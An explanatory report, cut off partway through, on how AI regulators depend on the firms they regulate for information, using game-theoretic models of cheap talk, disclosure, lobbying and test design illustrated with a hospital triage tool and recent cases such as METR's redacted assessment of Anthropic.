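# Risks when AI regulators learn mainly from the firms they regulate

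## What AI regulators need to know and who holds the information

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) learn much of what they know about it from the companies that build it. A regulator, such as a drug agency or aviation authority, is a public body with legal power to set and enforce requirements for an industry. A rule is a binding requirement that a regulator issues to carry out a law. In the usual US procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment, and the agency must consider the comments before it issues the final version (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*). Laws specific to AI are recent. The European Union's first obligations on general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots) began in August 2025, and laws on the most advanced models were signed in California that September and in New York that December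 (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*).

The firm behind a system nearly always knows more about it than the regulator does, which economists call information asymmetry. The same is true in other industries; an aircraft maker knows more about its wings than any official. This becomes a problem because the firm also has a stake in the rule and some choice over which facts reach the people who write it. Informational bias is a systematic lean in rules that comes from who supplied the evidence, even when officials are honest and want good rules. A regulator that is simply badly informed makes some rules too strict and others too lax, whereas under informational bias the mistakes tend to favour the same side. Informational bias also differs from regulatory capture, in which an industry, through its own actions, consistently turns regulation away from the public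 interest and towards its own.

### A hospital tool as an example

A health regulator might have to decide how closely clinicians must check an AI tool that sorts patients arriving at an emergency department by urgency, using their symptoms, vital signs and records. A strict rule would require a clinician to check every output before the department acts on it, while a light rule would require only spot checks.

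If the tool often ranks a patient with a heart attack behind one with a sprained ankle, the strict rule saves lives. If it rarely does, the strict rule takes clinicians away from patients to confirm rankings that were already right, which may leave patients worse off. The vendor probably prefers the light rule in both cases, since a hospital saves little by buying the tool if clinicians must still check every output. The regulator can therefore infer almost nothing from the vendor's preference. It needs to know how often the tool fails, and the vendor holds most of the data that would show this.

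Now suppose the vendor tried the tool in several hospitals but sends the regulator only the results from those where it did well. Every figure is accurate, and the officials read the file carefully and choose the light rule. That rule may still be wrong in the vendor's favour, even though nobody lied or took a bribe.

### What the regulator has to find out

To choose between the two rules, the regulator must know what the tool can do, how often it fails, what safeguards would cost, and how the tool behaves once hospitals rely on it. These four questions come up for almost any AI system, and the developer's information advantage is larger on some questions than on others.

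| What the rule-maker must know | What only the developer can observe | What others can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Performance of unreleased and in-house versions | Performance of the released product, given access and good test cases |
| Failure rates | Unpublished test results, and problems that came up in development | Errors that users and researchers catch |
| Cost of safeguards | Its own engineering costs, delays and expected loss of sales | Staff time and delay for the organisations that use the system |
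| Behaviour after release | Usage logs across all its customers, and whether its own safeguards were running | Each customer's own cases, and incidents that reach the press |

Capabilities are the easiest to check from outside, as long as the system is on the market. Kwon and Casper point out that once a system is released, users report problems, researchers analyze it, and journalists and competitors look for faults, whatever its maker chooses to disclose. Outsiders get none of this information about a system that a company uses only in-house. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the public.

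The developer has a larger information advantage on failure rates. According to Bengio and colleagues, the developer knows which data went into training, what safety problems arose during development, and how the system did on internal tests, while outsiders mostly do not. The triage vendor, for instance, would know whether its tool was trained on records from a children's hospital. Outsiders cannot answer such questions about the largest general-purpose models by building a copy, because development costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

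Yet a developer's own figures can mislead the developer too. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, in which models that scored well on standard tests still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. The study did not concern triage tools, but even an honest account of the vendor's trials might likewise overstate how well the tool will do in a crowded waiting room.

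Knowledge of costs is more evenly spread. Hospitals know better than the vendor how many hours full checking would take and what else their nurses would do with the time. Only the vendor knows what a redesign would cost it, or whether a strict rule would make it leave the market. Companies often claim during rulemaking that they would leave, and this is hard to test because it depends on their own plans.

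After release, each hospital sees its own patients and perhaps a few of its own near misses, while a vendor that collects data from every site can see patterns across them. The vendor also knows whether its safeguards were switched on, which outsiders may be unable to discover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses automatic filters to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, around 133 million exchanges. The figures come from Anthropic's own risk report.

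Companies have defensible reasons for keeping such things private. Bengio and colleagues cite intellectual property, competitive advantage and the security of the models, but add that secrecy can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed data. The new laws require companies to disclose only some of this information. Kwon and Casper read California's law as requiring confidential summaries of risk but not the underlying test data, and as setting up no independent check on the summaries. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where the US drug agency receives trial protocols and results before and during testing. A federal bill of 2025 would let officials demand code, data and the trained model, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular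 for systems used only inside a company, because regulators need information to oversee these systems but could compel companies to provide it only if oversight were already in place.

A dispute in London shows how much a firm can withhold. In the autumn of 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and documents but kept the right to redact what METR published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A House of Commons committee asked for the full text. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the redacted material could help other developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others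 to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the text but did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

The committee is a body of legislators, but a regulator without the power to compel disclosure would be in the same position. It would know what the outside experts concluded but could not inspect most of the grounds for their conclusions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which a state working group published in 2025, says more generally that disclosure improves outside scrutiny when the information is "available, shareable, legible, and verifiable".

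### How firms inform officials

Informational lobbying means using information, rather than money or threats, to influence a rule. Firms have six main channels for it.

- In meetings, company staff talk to officials or legislators, either in private or at a public hearing.
- In written comments, companies and anyone else who wishes to take part send the regulator their views and evidence on a proposed rule.
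- In a demonstration, a company shows officials its system at work and chooses the task, the conditions or the runs that they see.
- In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test products for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed or explained.
- On standards committees, engineers and other specialists, many of them company employees, agree technical specifications that a regulator may later adopt or accept as evidence of compliance.
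- Through voluntary test access, a company lets a public body run tests on its model, on terms that the two have agreed.

Regulators can also learn from staff exchanges and advisory panels. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, the policy researcher Moritz von Knebel cites the European Union's expert group on AI ethics, which had four ethicists among its 52 members.

The channels differ in how much the firm controls and whether outsiders can respond. Written comments in the United States mostly go on a public website, where a rival or a patients' group can read them and object. But objecting takes expertise, and von Knebel notes that citizens and public interest groups struggle to match the detail of industry submissions. Private meetings leave critics nothing to respond to. Sandboxes bring officials closer to a working product than comments or meetings do. Britain's financial regulator launched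 one of the first in 2016, and other sectors, including health, have since copied the model. Firms may like a sandbox even if officials learn little from it. Von Knebel warns that temporary schemes can leave little lasting knowledge inside the regulator, and that a sandbox may deepen dependence if it replaces the regulator's own expertise.

Officials have the most control when developers voluntarily give them access to models, because they can run the tests themselves. The main American example is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which the public could not obtain. CAISI is also industry's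 primary point of contact in the US government, so the office that tests the models also manages the relationship with the companies.

The companies take part by choice, so one that dislikes how testing is going can stop offering its models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported in June that a new framework for early access gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. The White House settled the details in August but had not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

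### The argument in five premises

The argument that this dependence tilts rules towards firms, and that something can be done about it, rests on five premises. The first three are meant to imply the fourth, but they are not enough on their own, because a regulator who knows too little might just as easily be too strict. Officials who distrust the triage vendor, for example, could demand full checking of a tool that does not need it. The rules will lean towards firms only if most of the missing evidence is unfavourable to the firm and officials don't make enough allowance for the fact that it is missing.

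1. Firms hold information that regulators need. The METR dispute and the unused filters are both instances. But developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, as Bengio and colleagues stress, so some of what the regulator lacks is knowledge that nobody has.

2. Firms' interests differ from the public's. Many of the harms from AI fall on people who neither make nor buy the system, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. In the hospital, the patient who waits too long bears the harm and the vendor keeps the sale. Against this, a vendor whose tool injures patients may lose its market, and some developers ask for regulation themselves: White points to an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes principles for safety legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

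3. Regulators cannot fully correct for what firms tell them. Private employers pay more for the specialists whom regulators need, and von Knebel argues that officials who fall behind the technology lose the ability to ask critical questions about it. An official does not need to understand the tool to understand the vendor's motives, however, and can discount its claims, ask for the missing trials and treat a refusal as bad news, a response whose limits economists have studied in models of lobbying.

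4. The rules therefore lean towards firms. The best evidence against this premise so far comes from Tran and colleagues, who examined 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI and found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, for comments of equal length. They looked for signs of what the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls information capture, control that comes from flooding a regulator with more technical material than it or others can process, and found little support for the idea that comments alone produce it. Their study covers the most public of the six channels, and it measures the evidence that went in, whereas the premise concerns the rules that came out.

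5. Other sources can reduce the lean at acceptable cost. The candidates are technical staff and powers of the regulator's own, and evidence from parties who gain if a firm's claims turn out to be wrong. A second reader can make a difference. With access to Anthropic's private data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July 2026 models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, as METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains. The difficulty is that outside reviewers often depend on the firm for access and public testers on politicians for their independence: Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from the company's internal report while it held an unused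 right to veto publication, and staff at CAISI, which now has a new name, have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The health regulator could avoid some of this by running its own trial on hospital records. It would have to pay for the trial and wait for the results, and whether that is worth doing depends on how much harm the wrong rule would cause in the meantime.

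## When a regulator can believe what a firm says

Before paying for its own trial, the health regulator would want to know how much it can learn from the vendor for free. The vendor has a motive to slant its account, and the officials know this. Economists have studied this situation since the early 1980s, and most of their results depend on whether anyone can check what the better-informed side says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) divides the theory into two branches, one where the informed party can claim anything and one where it can withhold information but cannot lie.

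### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. An informed sender gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that matters to both. They proved that when the two want different things, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof and corrected it, and the theorem still holds.

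The triage tool is a worked example. The rule's strictness is the share of the tool's outputs that a clinician must check, from 0 to 1. The right share depends on how often the tool fails, which the vendor knows and the regulator doesn't. The regulator thinks every share is equally likely to be the right one. The vendor always wants a share 0.1 below the right one. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual rule and the one it wants, so one large miss is worse than several small ones that add up to the same distance.

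Suppose the right share is 0.6 and the vendor says 0.5. A regulator who recognizes the understatement adds 0.1 back. But a vendor who expects this correction will say 0.4, so the regulator will need to add 0.2, and so on. No fixed correction works, because the vendor faces no penalty for lowering its figure again.

Vaguer talk can survive. Let the vendor say only "low" or "high", with "low" meaning that the right share is below some cutoff *c*. On hearing "low", the regulator's best rule is the middle of the lower range, *c*/2. On hearing "high", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + *c*)/2. The vendor will sort its cases honestly only if, exactly at the cutoff, it doesn't care which word it uses. There it wants a rule of *c* − 0.1, so that value must lie halfway between the two rules:

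*c* − 0.1 = (1 + 2*c*)/4, which gives *c* = 0.7.

The two rules are therefore 0.35 and 0.85. A vendor does better by saying "low" if its tool needs less than 0.7 and "high" if it needs more. Neither side gains by departing from this pattern.

With no information, the regulator would set the rule at 0.5, with an expected squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. For a range of width *w*, the expected squared error is *w*²/12, so with two messages it is 0.7 × 0.7²/12 + 0.3 × 0.3²/12, or 0.031. Even though nobody can check the messages, they remove more than 60% of the error. "Low" covers seven-tenths of the scale and "high" only three-tenths, so the regulator can estimate the truth much more precisely when the firm admits that the tool needs heavy checking than when it offers reassurance.

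In general, the cutoff is 0.5 plus twice the gap between the two sides' preferences. When the gap reaches 0.25, the cutoff reaches 1, the vendor says "low" in every case, and the regulator learns nothing. At a gap of 0.05 the vendor can credibly use three messages, and at 0.01 it can use seven. Crawford and Sobel prove the general version, that talk is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. These results assume that the two sides settle on the most detailed pattern available. There is always another equilibrium in which the regulator ignores the vendor and the vendor, knowing this, says nothing useful. So 0.031 is the best cheap talk can do at a gap of 0.1, and a regulator may well do worse.

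### Vague rules and tilted rules

Firms know more than the regulator and want something different, but this doesn't tilt the rules in their favour on average, as long as the regulator discounts what they say correctly. The regulator sets a rule of 0.35 seven times in ten and 0.85 three times in ten, which averages 0.5, exactly the average share needed. The vendor would have preferred an average of 0.4. The rules do fit individual tools less well. A tool that needs 0.6 gets 0.35, which is too lax, and a tool that needs 0.1 also gets 0.35, which is too strict.

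A tilt in the rules needs some further cause, and credulity is the obvious one. If officials take the vendor's number at face value, the average rule drops to about 0.4. Yet the credulous regulator's expected squared error is only about 0.01, against 0.031 for the alert one, because it never misses by more than 0.1, while an alert regulator who hears "low" can miss by 0.35. Officials on good terms with a vendor, who get detailed numbers and mostly believe them, may therefore write rules that are more accurate but tilted. The arrangement would look like a success from inside the agency. But once the gap exceeds about a third of the scale, ignoring the vendor altogether is better than believing it, and officials also have to guess how large the gap is.

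Some theorists have concluded that a little bias in a regulator may be worth accepting. *Delegation and Lobbying*, a survey by Groll and O'Halloran (2025), describes work by Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which agencies become partly "captured" because industry will share what it knows only with officials whose preferences are closer to its own. In the triage example, if the official wants a rule 0.05 below the right one, halfway to the vendor's position, the vendor can then send three credible messages. The public's expected squared error falls from 0.031 to 0.018, even after counting the official's own bias. However, rules are 0.05 too lax on average for as long as that official holds the post.

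The no-lean result also requires the regulator to start with an accurate estimate of how often tools need heavy checking. If an agency new to AI formed its estimate from several years of vendor briefings, the estimate is already tilted before the vendor says anything about this particular tool, and weighing the new message carefully will not correct it.

Vagueness hurts the vendor too. Its expected loss, on the same squared measure, is 0.041 when it can only say "low" or "high", and would be 0.01 if it could prove the truth and the regulator acted on it. A vendor therefore has reason to want a way to make its claims checkable before it knows how its tool will turn out.

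### Evidence a firm can withhold but not fake

Verifiable disclosure is evidence that a firm can withhold but cannot forge. A complete set of trial records that an auditor has matched to patients would come close. Kartik credits Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published on it in 1981, with starting this branch of the theory. They found that under the right conditions, even a regulator with no power to demand information will learn nearly everything, a result economists call unravelling.

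Suppose the safety of triage tools is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each vendor has a trial result showing exactly how safe its tool is. Each vendor wants as much leniency as possible, and the regulator grants leniency equal to the safety it expects.

1. If every vendor stays silent, the regulator expects average safety, 0.5, from each of them.
2. A vendor with a result above 0.5 now does better by publishing it, so all of these publish.
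3. The vendors still silent have an average safety of 0.25. Those between 0.25 and 0.5 are now better off publishing, and they do.
4. The average among the rest falls to 0.125, and the same thing happens again, with no stopping point until only the very worst vendor has nothing to gain by speaking.

The regulator ends up correctly assuming the worst when a firm stays silent. If this worked in practice, the third premise, that regulators can't fully correct for what firms tell them, would be false for anything a firm could prove.

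The argument breaks down when the regulator can't tell whether a silent vendor has any evidence to hide. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers keep back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without harming the business. In his model outsiders know only the chance that the manager is informed. Give each triage vendor a 0.8 chance of holding a trial result, and let *t* be the safety that the regulator infers from silence. Vendors with results above *t* publish and those below it keep quiet. The silent group then contains the 0.2 of vendors who have no result, whose tools average 0.5, and a further 0.8*t* who are hiding one, whose tools average *t*/2. The regulator's inference is correct only if the average of this mixed group equals *t*:

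(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8*t* × *t*/2) / (0.2 + 0.8*t*) = *t*.

This simplifies to 4*t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* is about 0.31. Every vendor whose result falls below that stays silent. These vendors are about a quarter of all vendors and a little over half of the silent ones. The regulator values every silent vendor's tool at about 0.31, which is right on average. But this undervalues the tools of vendors that never ran a trial, which are worth 0.5 on average, and overvalues those of vendors hiding a bad result, which are worth about 0.15 on average.

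Selection that the regulator doesn't see can make its decisions too lenient on average. Suppose officials believe that only half of vendors run such trials, when 80% do. They will estimate the safety of a tool submitted without evidence at 0.41, more vendors will hide their results, and average leniency will rise to 0.55 although average safety is still 0.5. If officials instead treat a tool without evidence as an average tool, average leniency rises to 0.6. The vendor in the earlier example, who sent in results only from the hospitals where its tool did well, benefits from the same mistake. An AI developer may benefit too, since outsiders seldom know which internal tests it has run, and a developer that designs its own tests has even more room for selection.

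A firm may also stay silent because disclosure would cost it money. Dye left out of his analysis what he called proprietary information, whose release can change a firm's future earnings, for instance by helping a rival. Suppose all the triage vendors hold results, and publishing costs each of them 0.1 in the same units. Then a vendor publishes only if its result, minus 0.1, is higher than the average for the silent group, and the unravelling stops at 0.2. Anthropic gave this type of reason when it refused to give the Commons committee the full METR text. A regulator can't easily tell whether such a cost is real or an excuse, and if it overestimates the cost, it will judge silent firms too favourably.

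A firm can also avoid having to choose whether to disclose bad news by never finding out. Unravelling cannot bring out evidence that doesn't exist. Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, takes Crawford and Sobel's set-up and lets the sender decide what to learn, at a cost, before it speaks. The sender has little reason to pay for detail it would later blur. Similarly, a vendor has little reason to pay for a safety trial if it would have to hide a bad result, at some risk to itself. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, a study of how US agencies get information from industry, note that a firm benefits from ignorance if knowledge would bring pressure for costly changes.

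Even when the law requires a firm to disclose information, the regulator may not be able to tell whether the disclosure is complete. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of Oraflex, a drug that Eli Lilly applied to sell in the United States. American law makes trial data a condition of approval, but the company left deaths among overseas patients out of its application, and nothing in the officials' thick file revealed the omission. Eli Lilly later pleaded guilty and withdrew the drug, by which time Oraflex had reportedly caused about fifty deaths in the United States.

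### Do people distrust silence enough?

The remaining condition for unravelling is that the receiver draws the harsh inference from silence and the sender expects this. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory with a game much simpler than any rulemaking. The sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the receiver or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. If unravelling were complete, senders would show every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 when the sender said nothing.

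The senders showed good numbers and withheld bad ones, so the process started but did not finish. The experimenters also asked both sides what they expected. Senders withheld more when they thought receivers would guess generously, and on average they were right about what receivers would do. Receivers acted in line with their stated beliefs, but many believed the hidden numbers were better than they were, and the senders took advantage of this.

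It is uncertain how far this carries over to regulators. Unlike laboratory subjects, officials at a drug agency have read hundreds of company files and have colleagues and lawyers to prompt them. But the subjects knew for certain that the sender had a number, while a regulator often doesn't know whether a firm has anything to disclose. The experimenters also limit their finding of too little scepticism to play without repeated feedback, and an AI regulator gets very little feedback. It writes few rules, and it may learn years later, or never, what a silent firm had in its files. A column on the subject at VoxEU, an economics site, urged policymakers to help customers "understand the sound of silence", but in rulemaking policymakers must interpret the silence themselves.

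### Lobbying as a costly signal

A firm may be able to persuade a regulator by spending money even when the regulator doesn't believe what it says. Jan Potters and Frans van Winden modeled this in 1992, and Groll and O'Halloran count their model among the standard accounts of lobbying as information. In an invented example, the regulator thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the triage tool is reliable, so without more information it will choose the strict rule. A light rule is worth 5 to the vendor if the tool is reliable and 2 if it isn't, since hospitals would soon drop a bad tool. A full lobbying campaign costs 3.

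Only a vendor with a reliable tool will pay for the lobbying campaign, because a vendor with a bad tool would not find it worthwhile. The regulator can therefore tell from the spending alone which tools are reliable. It can grant the light rule to vendors that lobby and refuse it to those that don't without making a mistake.

Now suppose the campaign costs 1. Both kinds of vendor are tempted to lobby, but if both always did, the regulator would learn nothing and refuse them all. In equilibrium, the reliable vendor always lobbies, the unreliable one lobbies two times in three, and the regulator gives way half the time when lobbied. It decides wrongly in 40% of cases, as often as it would without lobbying. Without lobbying, all the mistakes were too strict, but now half are too lax. Inexpensive lobbying therefore shifts the errors in the vendor's favour without reducing their number. What counts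 as inexpensive depends on the stakes, and a campaign that would ruin a start-up may be a trivial expense for a company that could gain or lose billions from the rule.

Potters and van Winden also insist that a firm's spending supports its claim only if the firm gains more from being believed when the claim is true. In the example, the vendor gained more from the light rule when the light rule was correct. The reverse is at least as plausible. If full checking would expose a bad tool's failures, the vendor of the bad tool has more to lose from it, and a big campaign should then make the regulator more worried. Heavy spending is therefore better evidence of a safeguard's cost than of a tool's danger, because a firm will spend more to avoid a safeguard that really would be ruinous, while there is no such link between spending and safety.

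Potters and van Winden also tested their theory in the laboratory. *The Performance of Professionals and Students in an Experimental Study of Lobbying*, a working paper, covers 143 undergraduates and 30 public affairs officials who played either the informed or the responding side of a signalling game, in which sending a message had a low or a high cost. It reports no significant or systematic difference between the two groups. But the published version, *Professionals and students in a lobbying experiment* (2000), reports that the professionals played closer to the theory, sent messages that distinguished good cases from bad more clearly, and earned more money. This is weak support for the theory, because only 30 professionals took part and the conclusion changed between versions, but it does at least suggest that the theory isn't hopelessly far from how lobbyists think.

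Lobbying can weaken a rule without giving the regulator any new information. In Groll and O'Halloran's model, the agency and the industry both know all the facts. The agency proposes a rule, and the industry then spends effort to weaken it through testimony, appeals to politicians or the threat of a lawsuit. The final rule equals the agency's preferred strictness minus β/2α, where α measures how costly lobbying is for the industry and β how unpleasant it is for the agency. If the agency wants 0.5, with α at 1 and β at 0.2, the outcome is 0.4. If β is 1 instead, the outcome is no regulation. The industry doesn't have to lobby because the agency gives in beforehand, so an observer who counted meetings and comments would not detect the industry's influence.

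Groll and O'Halloran recommend that the legislature appoint an agency head who is stricter than itself, by exactly the amount that pressure will soften the agency's decisions. Gailmard and Patty's work suggests appointing a head who is closer to the industry. The recommendations conflict because they address different problems. A softer official helps when the agency lacks facts, and a tougher one helps when it has the facts but wants to avoid more lawsuits. An AI regulator could easily have both problems at once, and neither model offers much guidance on which to prioritize.

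### Why a whole industry may keep quiet

Unravelling depends on each vendor being rewarded for its own good result, but a rule usually binds the whole industry. If one vendor shows that triage tools can be made safer at modest cost, the regulator may require every vendor to make the improvement. Coglianese and colleagues argue that each firm then has an interest in the others staying silent, a problem they call "collective inaction". Ordinary collective action fails when too few people take part, whereas collective inaction fails if even one firm discloses what it knows.

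They illustrate it with a game between two firms, each of which can stay silent or reveal what it knows. The payoffs are invented, and firm A's are listed first.

| | Both silent | Only A reveals | Only B reveals | Both reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal interests | 10, 10 | 8, 0 | 0, 8 | 6, 6 |
| B gains if B alone reveals | 10, 10 | 8, 0 | 0, 11 | 4, 6 |

When the firms have equal interests, each prefers to stay silent if it is confident enough that the other will too. On these numbers, a firm should talk first if it sees more than a one-in-four chance that the other will talk. In the second row, firm B does better by talking whether or not A talks. A can work this out, so it talks too and ends with 4 instead of 10. The regulator may be able to turn the first game into the second by giving the firm that comes forward a slightly better deal.

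Coglianese and colleagues describe real cases in which one firm broke its industry's silence. In the 1970s the makers of aerosol sprays tried to stay united against a ban on chlorofluorocarbons, the propellant gases that damage the ozone layer. S.C. Johnson then announced that it would remove them from all its products, which showed officials that a ban was feasible. The company could do this because it had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and used the gases in only a small part of its range. American road safety officials got a workable standard for rating tyres only after one manufacturer, Uniroyal, broke with the others and submitted its own proposal.

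These firms told the truth because it suited them, and a regulator has to keep that motive in mind. Coglianese and colleagues note that a rule adding ten dollars to one firm's unit costs can help that firm if it adds twenty to its competitors'. An AI company that asks for strict rules may therefore be admitting something against its own interest, which the cheap-talk model gives officials reason to take seriously, or it may be asking for rules that would hurt its rivals more. To tell which, officials would need to know how much the rules would cost the company and its rivals.

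Industries discourage firms from talking to regulators by punishing those that do. A former vice president of a large retailer told Coglianese and colleagues that after the company cooperated with regulators, trade association leaders and others in the industry attacked it, and competitors sometimes tried to delay its building projects. Employees who talk risk their jobs and may not find another in the same industry. Regulators respond by promising confidentiality, which helped the US drug agency find informants inside tobacco companies in the 1990s after its own laboratory tests for added nicotine had produced nothing useful. But critics can't examine a confidential tip. Coglianese and colleagues accept this and defend some secrecy in rulemaking. Their case is strongest when the tip is damaging to the industry, but the same secrecy would also shield a firm's flattering account from scrutiny.

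They can't tell from their cases how often silence succeeds. This gap is hard to avoid, because episodes mostly leave a record only when somebody talked. They also simplify the choice to full, truthful disclosure or none, which leaves out selective disclosure.

Silence need not favour industry if the regulator can act on its suspicions. Often it can't, because it must be able to justify a rule in court, so the default rule matters. Suppose that the law lets the health regulator require checks on more than 0.2 of outputs only if it can document the need, and that vendors want as few checks as possible. Vendors whose tools need less than 0.2 will prove it and get a lighter rule. The rest will say nothing and get 0.2. The average rule is then 0.18, although the average need is 0.5. The officials know that the silent vendors' tools need 0.6 on average, but they can't require more than 0.2 without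 documenting the need. If the default were 0.8, vendors whose tools need less than that would prove it, and the average rule would be 0.48.

The usual remedy is to compel disclosure. Coglianese and colleagues list its weaknesses: the agency needs authority from the legislature, has to know what to ask for, and can rarely prove that an answer is incomplete. American law required chemical companies to give the Environmental Protection Agency their studies of toxic substances, with fines of up to $25,000 a day for each violation. When the agency offered a temporary amnesty to firms that had failed to comply, they handed over 11,000 studies it had never seen.

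## Demonstrations and firm-run tests as evidence

Firms choose which evidence to hand over, and they also produce much of it. The triage vendor can invite officials to watch its tool rank a morning's patients, or it can pay for a test and send them the score. In either case, what officials learn depends on choices the vendor has already made, even if nothing they see is false.

A firm has to control only one of the task, the conditions and the runs for a showing to count as a demonstration. The table shows who usually chooses these in a demonstration and in three similar kinds of evidence.

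| Kind of evidence | Who picks the task | Who sets the conditions | Who decides which runs to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The firm | The firm | The firm |
| Benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) | Whoever built the benchmark | Often the firm, which runs the test itself | Often the firm |
| Trial | The firm and the regulator, in a protocol written beforehand | The same protocol | Nobody, because the protocol requires every result |
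| Audit | An outside examiner | The examiner, within the access it has | The examiner |

You can't reliably tell from a report's title whether it describes a test or a demonstration. If a vendor runs a trial in twelve hospitals and leaves out the four with the worst results, it has produced a demonstration.

### A test designed to persuade

A firm can gain from choosing the test even if it reports the result honestly and the regulator knows exactly how the test works. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, proved this with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge wants the right verdict. The prosecutor chooses the investigation but must report whatever it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow also applied the theory to lobbyists, and their numbers can be used unchanged for the triage tool.

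Suppose 30% of triage tools are safe enough for spot checks, and neither the vendor nor the regulator yet knows whether a particular tool is. The regulator thinks a rule that is too lax is as bad as one that is too strict, so it chooses the light rule if the tool is at least 50% likely to be safe enough. The vendor wants the light rule regardless. Without a test, the regulator chooses the strict rule every time and is wrong in 30% of cases. With a perfect test, it would choose the light rule in 30% of cases and never be wrong.

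The vendor does better with a more lenient test. Let every safe tool pass, and let unsafe tools pass with probability *p*. After a pass, the chance that the tool is safe is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*p*).

The vendor wants *p*, the chance that an unsafe tool passes, to be as high as possible without the probability that a passing tool is safe falling below 0.5. This gives *p* = 3/7. The tool then passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, so the regulator chooses the light rule 60% of the time. In a hospital, the vendor might get close to this by filling the test with clear-cut patients, so that many unsafe tools pass.

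Kamenica (2019), reviewing the theory, stresses that its decision-makers understand how the information came about and respond rationally to it. The officials here aren't fooled, because they know that a tool that passes is as likely to be unsafe as safe. They are still wrong in 30% of cases, as often as they would be with no test, but their mistakes are now all unsafe tools under the light rule instead of safe tools under the strict one. So control over the design of the test can be enough to make rules lean towards firms, even without the third premise, that regulators can't fully correct for what firms tell them.

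The vendor's gain depends on the regulator's standard of proof. If officials required a 0.9 chance of safety, the vendor's best test would pass only one in 21 unsafe tools. Officials would then choose the light rule in 33% of cases, and wrongly in about 3% of all cases. A demanding regulator therefore gets a much more informative test from the same vendor. Robertson studied a judge who minds a wrongful conviction more than she values a just verdict, and found that the prosecutor gains from persuasion even when her aversion is extreme, but only if the prosecutor doesn't underestimate it. Similarly, a vendor that designed its test for a standard of 0.5 would fail to persuade an agency that required 0.9. An agency that wants good tests has reason to announce its standard early and keep to it.

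The vendor's gain also depends on the regulator having only two options. If the regulator could set the share of outputs that clinicians must check equal to the chance that the tool is unsafe, the average share would be 0.7 whatever test the vendor designed, because a test can't change the average of a rational regulator's beliefs. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, gives a related example in which a politician designs a pilot of a new policy, hoping the result will make a bureaucrat work harder on it. If the two start with the same beliefs, and each further piece of good news adds less effort than the last, no pilot helps the politician. Graded rules would protect a regulator in the same way, but many product decisions are yes or no.

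The assumption of honest reporting can be relaxed somewhat. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a sender who can sometimes replace the official report with a message of its own. Suppose the triage vendor can turn a fail into a pass in some share of cases, and the regulator knows the share but not which cases. As long as the share is below 3/7, the vendor can make the official test stricter to compensate and still get the light rule 60% of the time. Above 3/7, a pass no longer persuades the regulator, and even vendors with safe tools get the strict rule. Vendors therefore have some interest in a testing process they can't easily tamper with.

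### Showing the best run

Rehearsal gives the vendor a different advantage, because the regulator may not know it happened. Suppose each run tests the tool on a batch of hard cases. A safe tool passes a run with probability 0.95 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2, and 30% of tools are safe, as before.

If officials see a single unrehearsed run and the tool passes, the chance that it is safe rises to

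(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.67.

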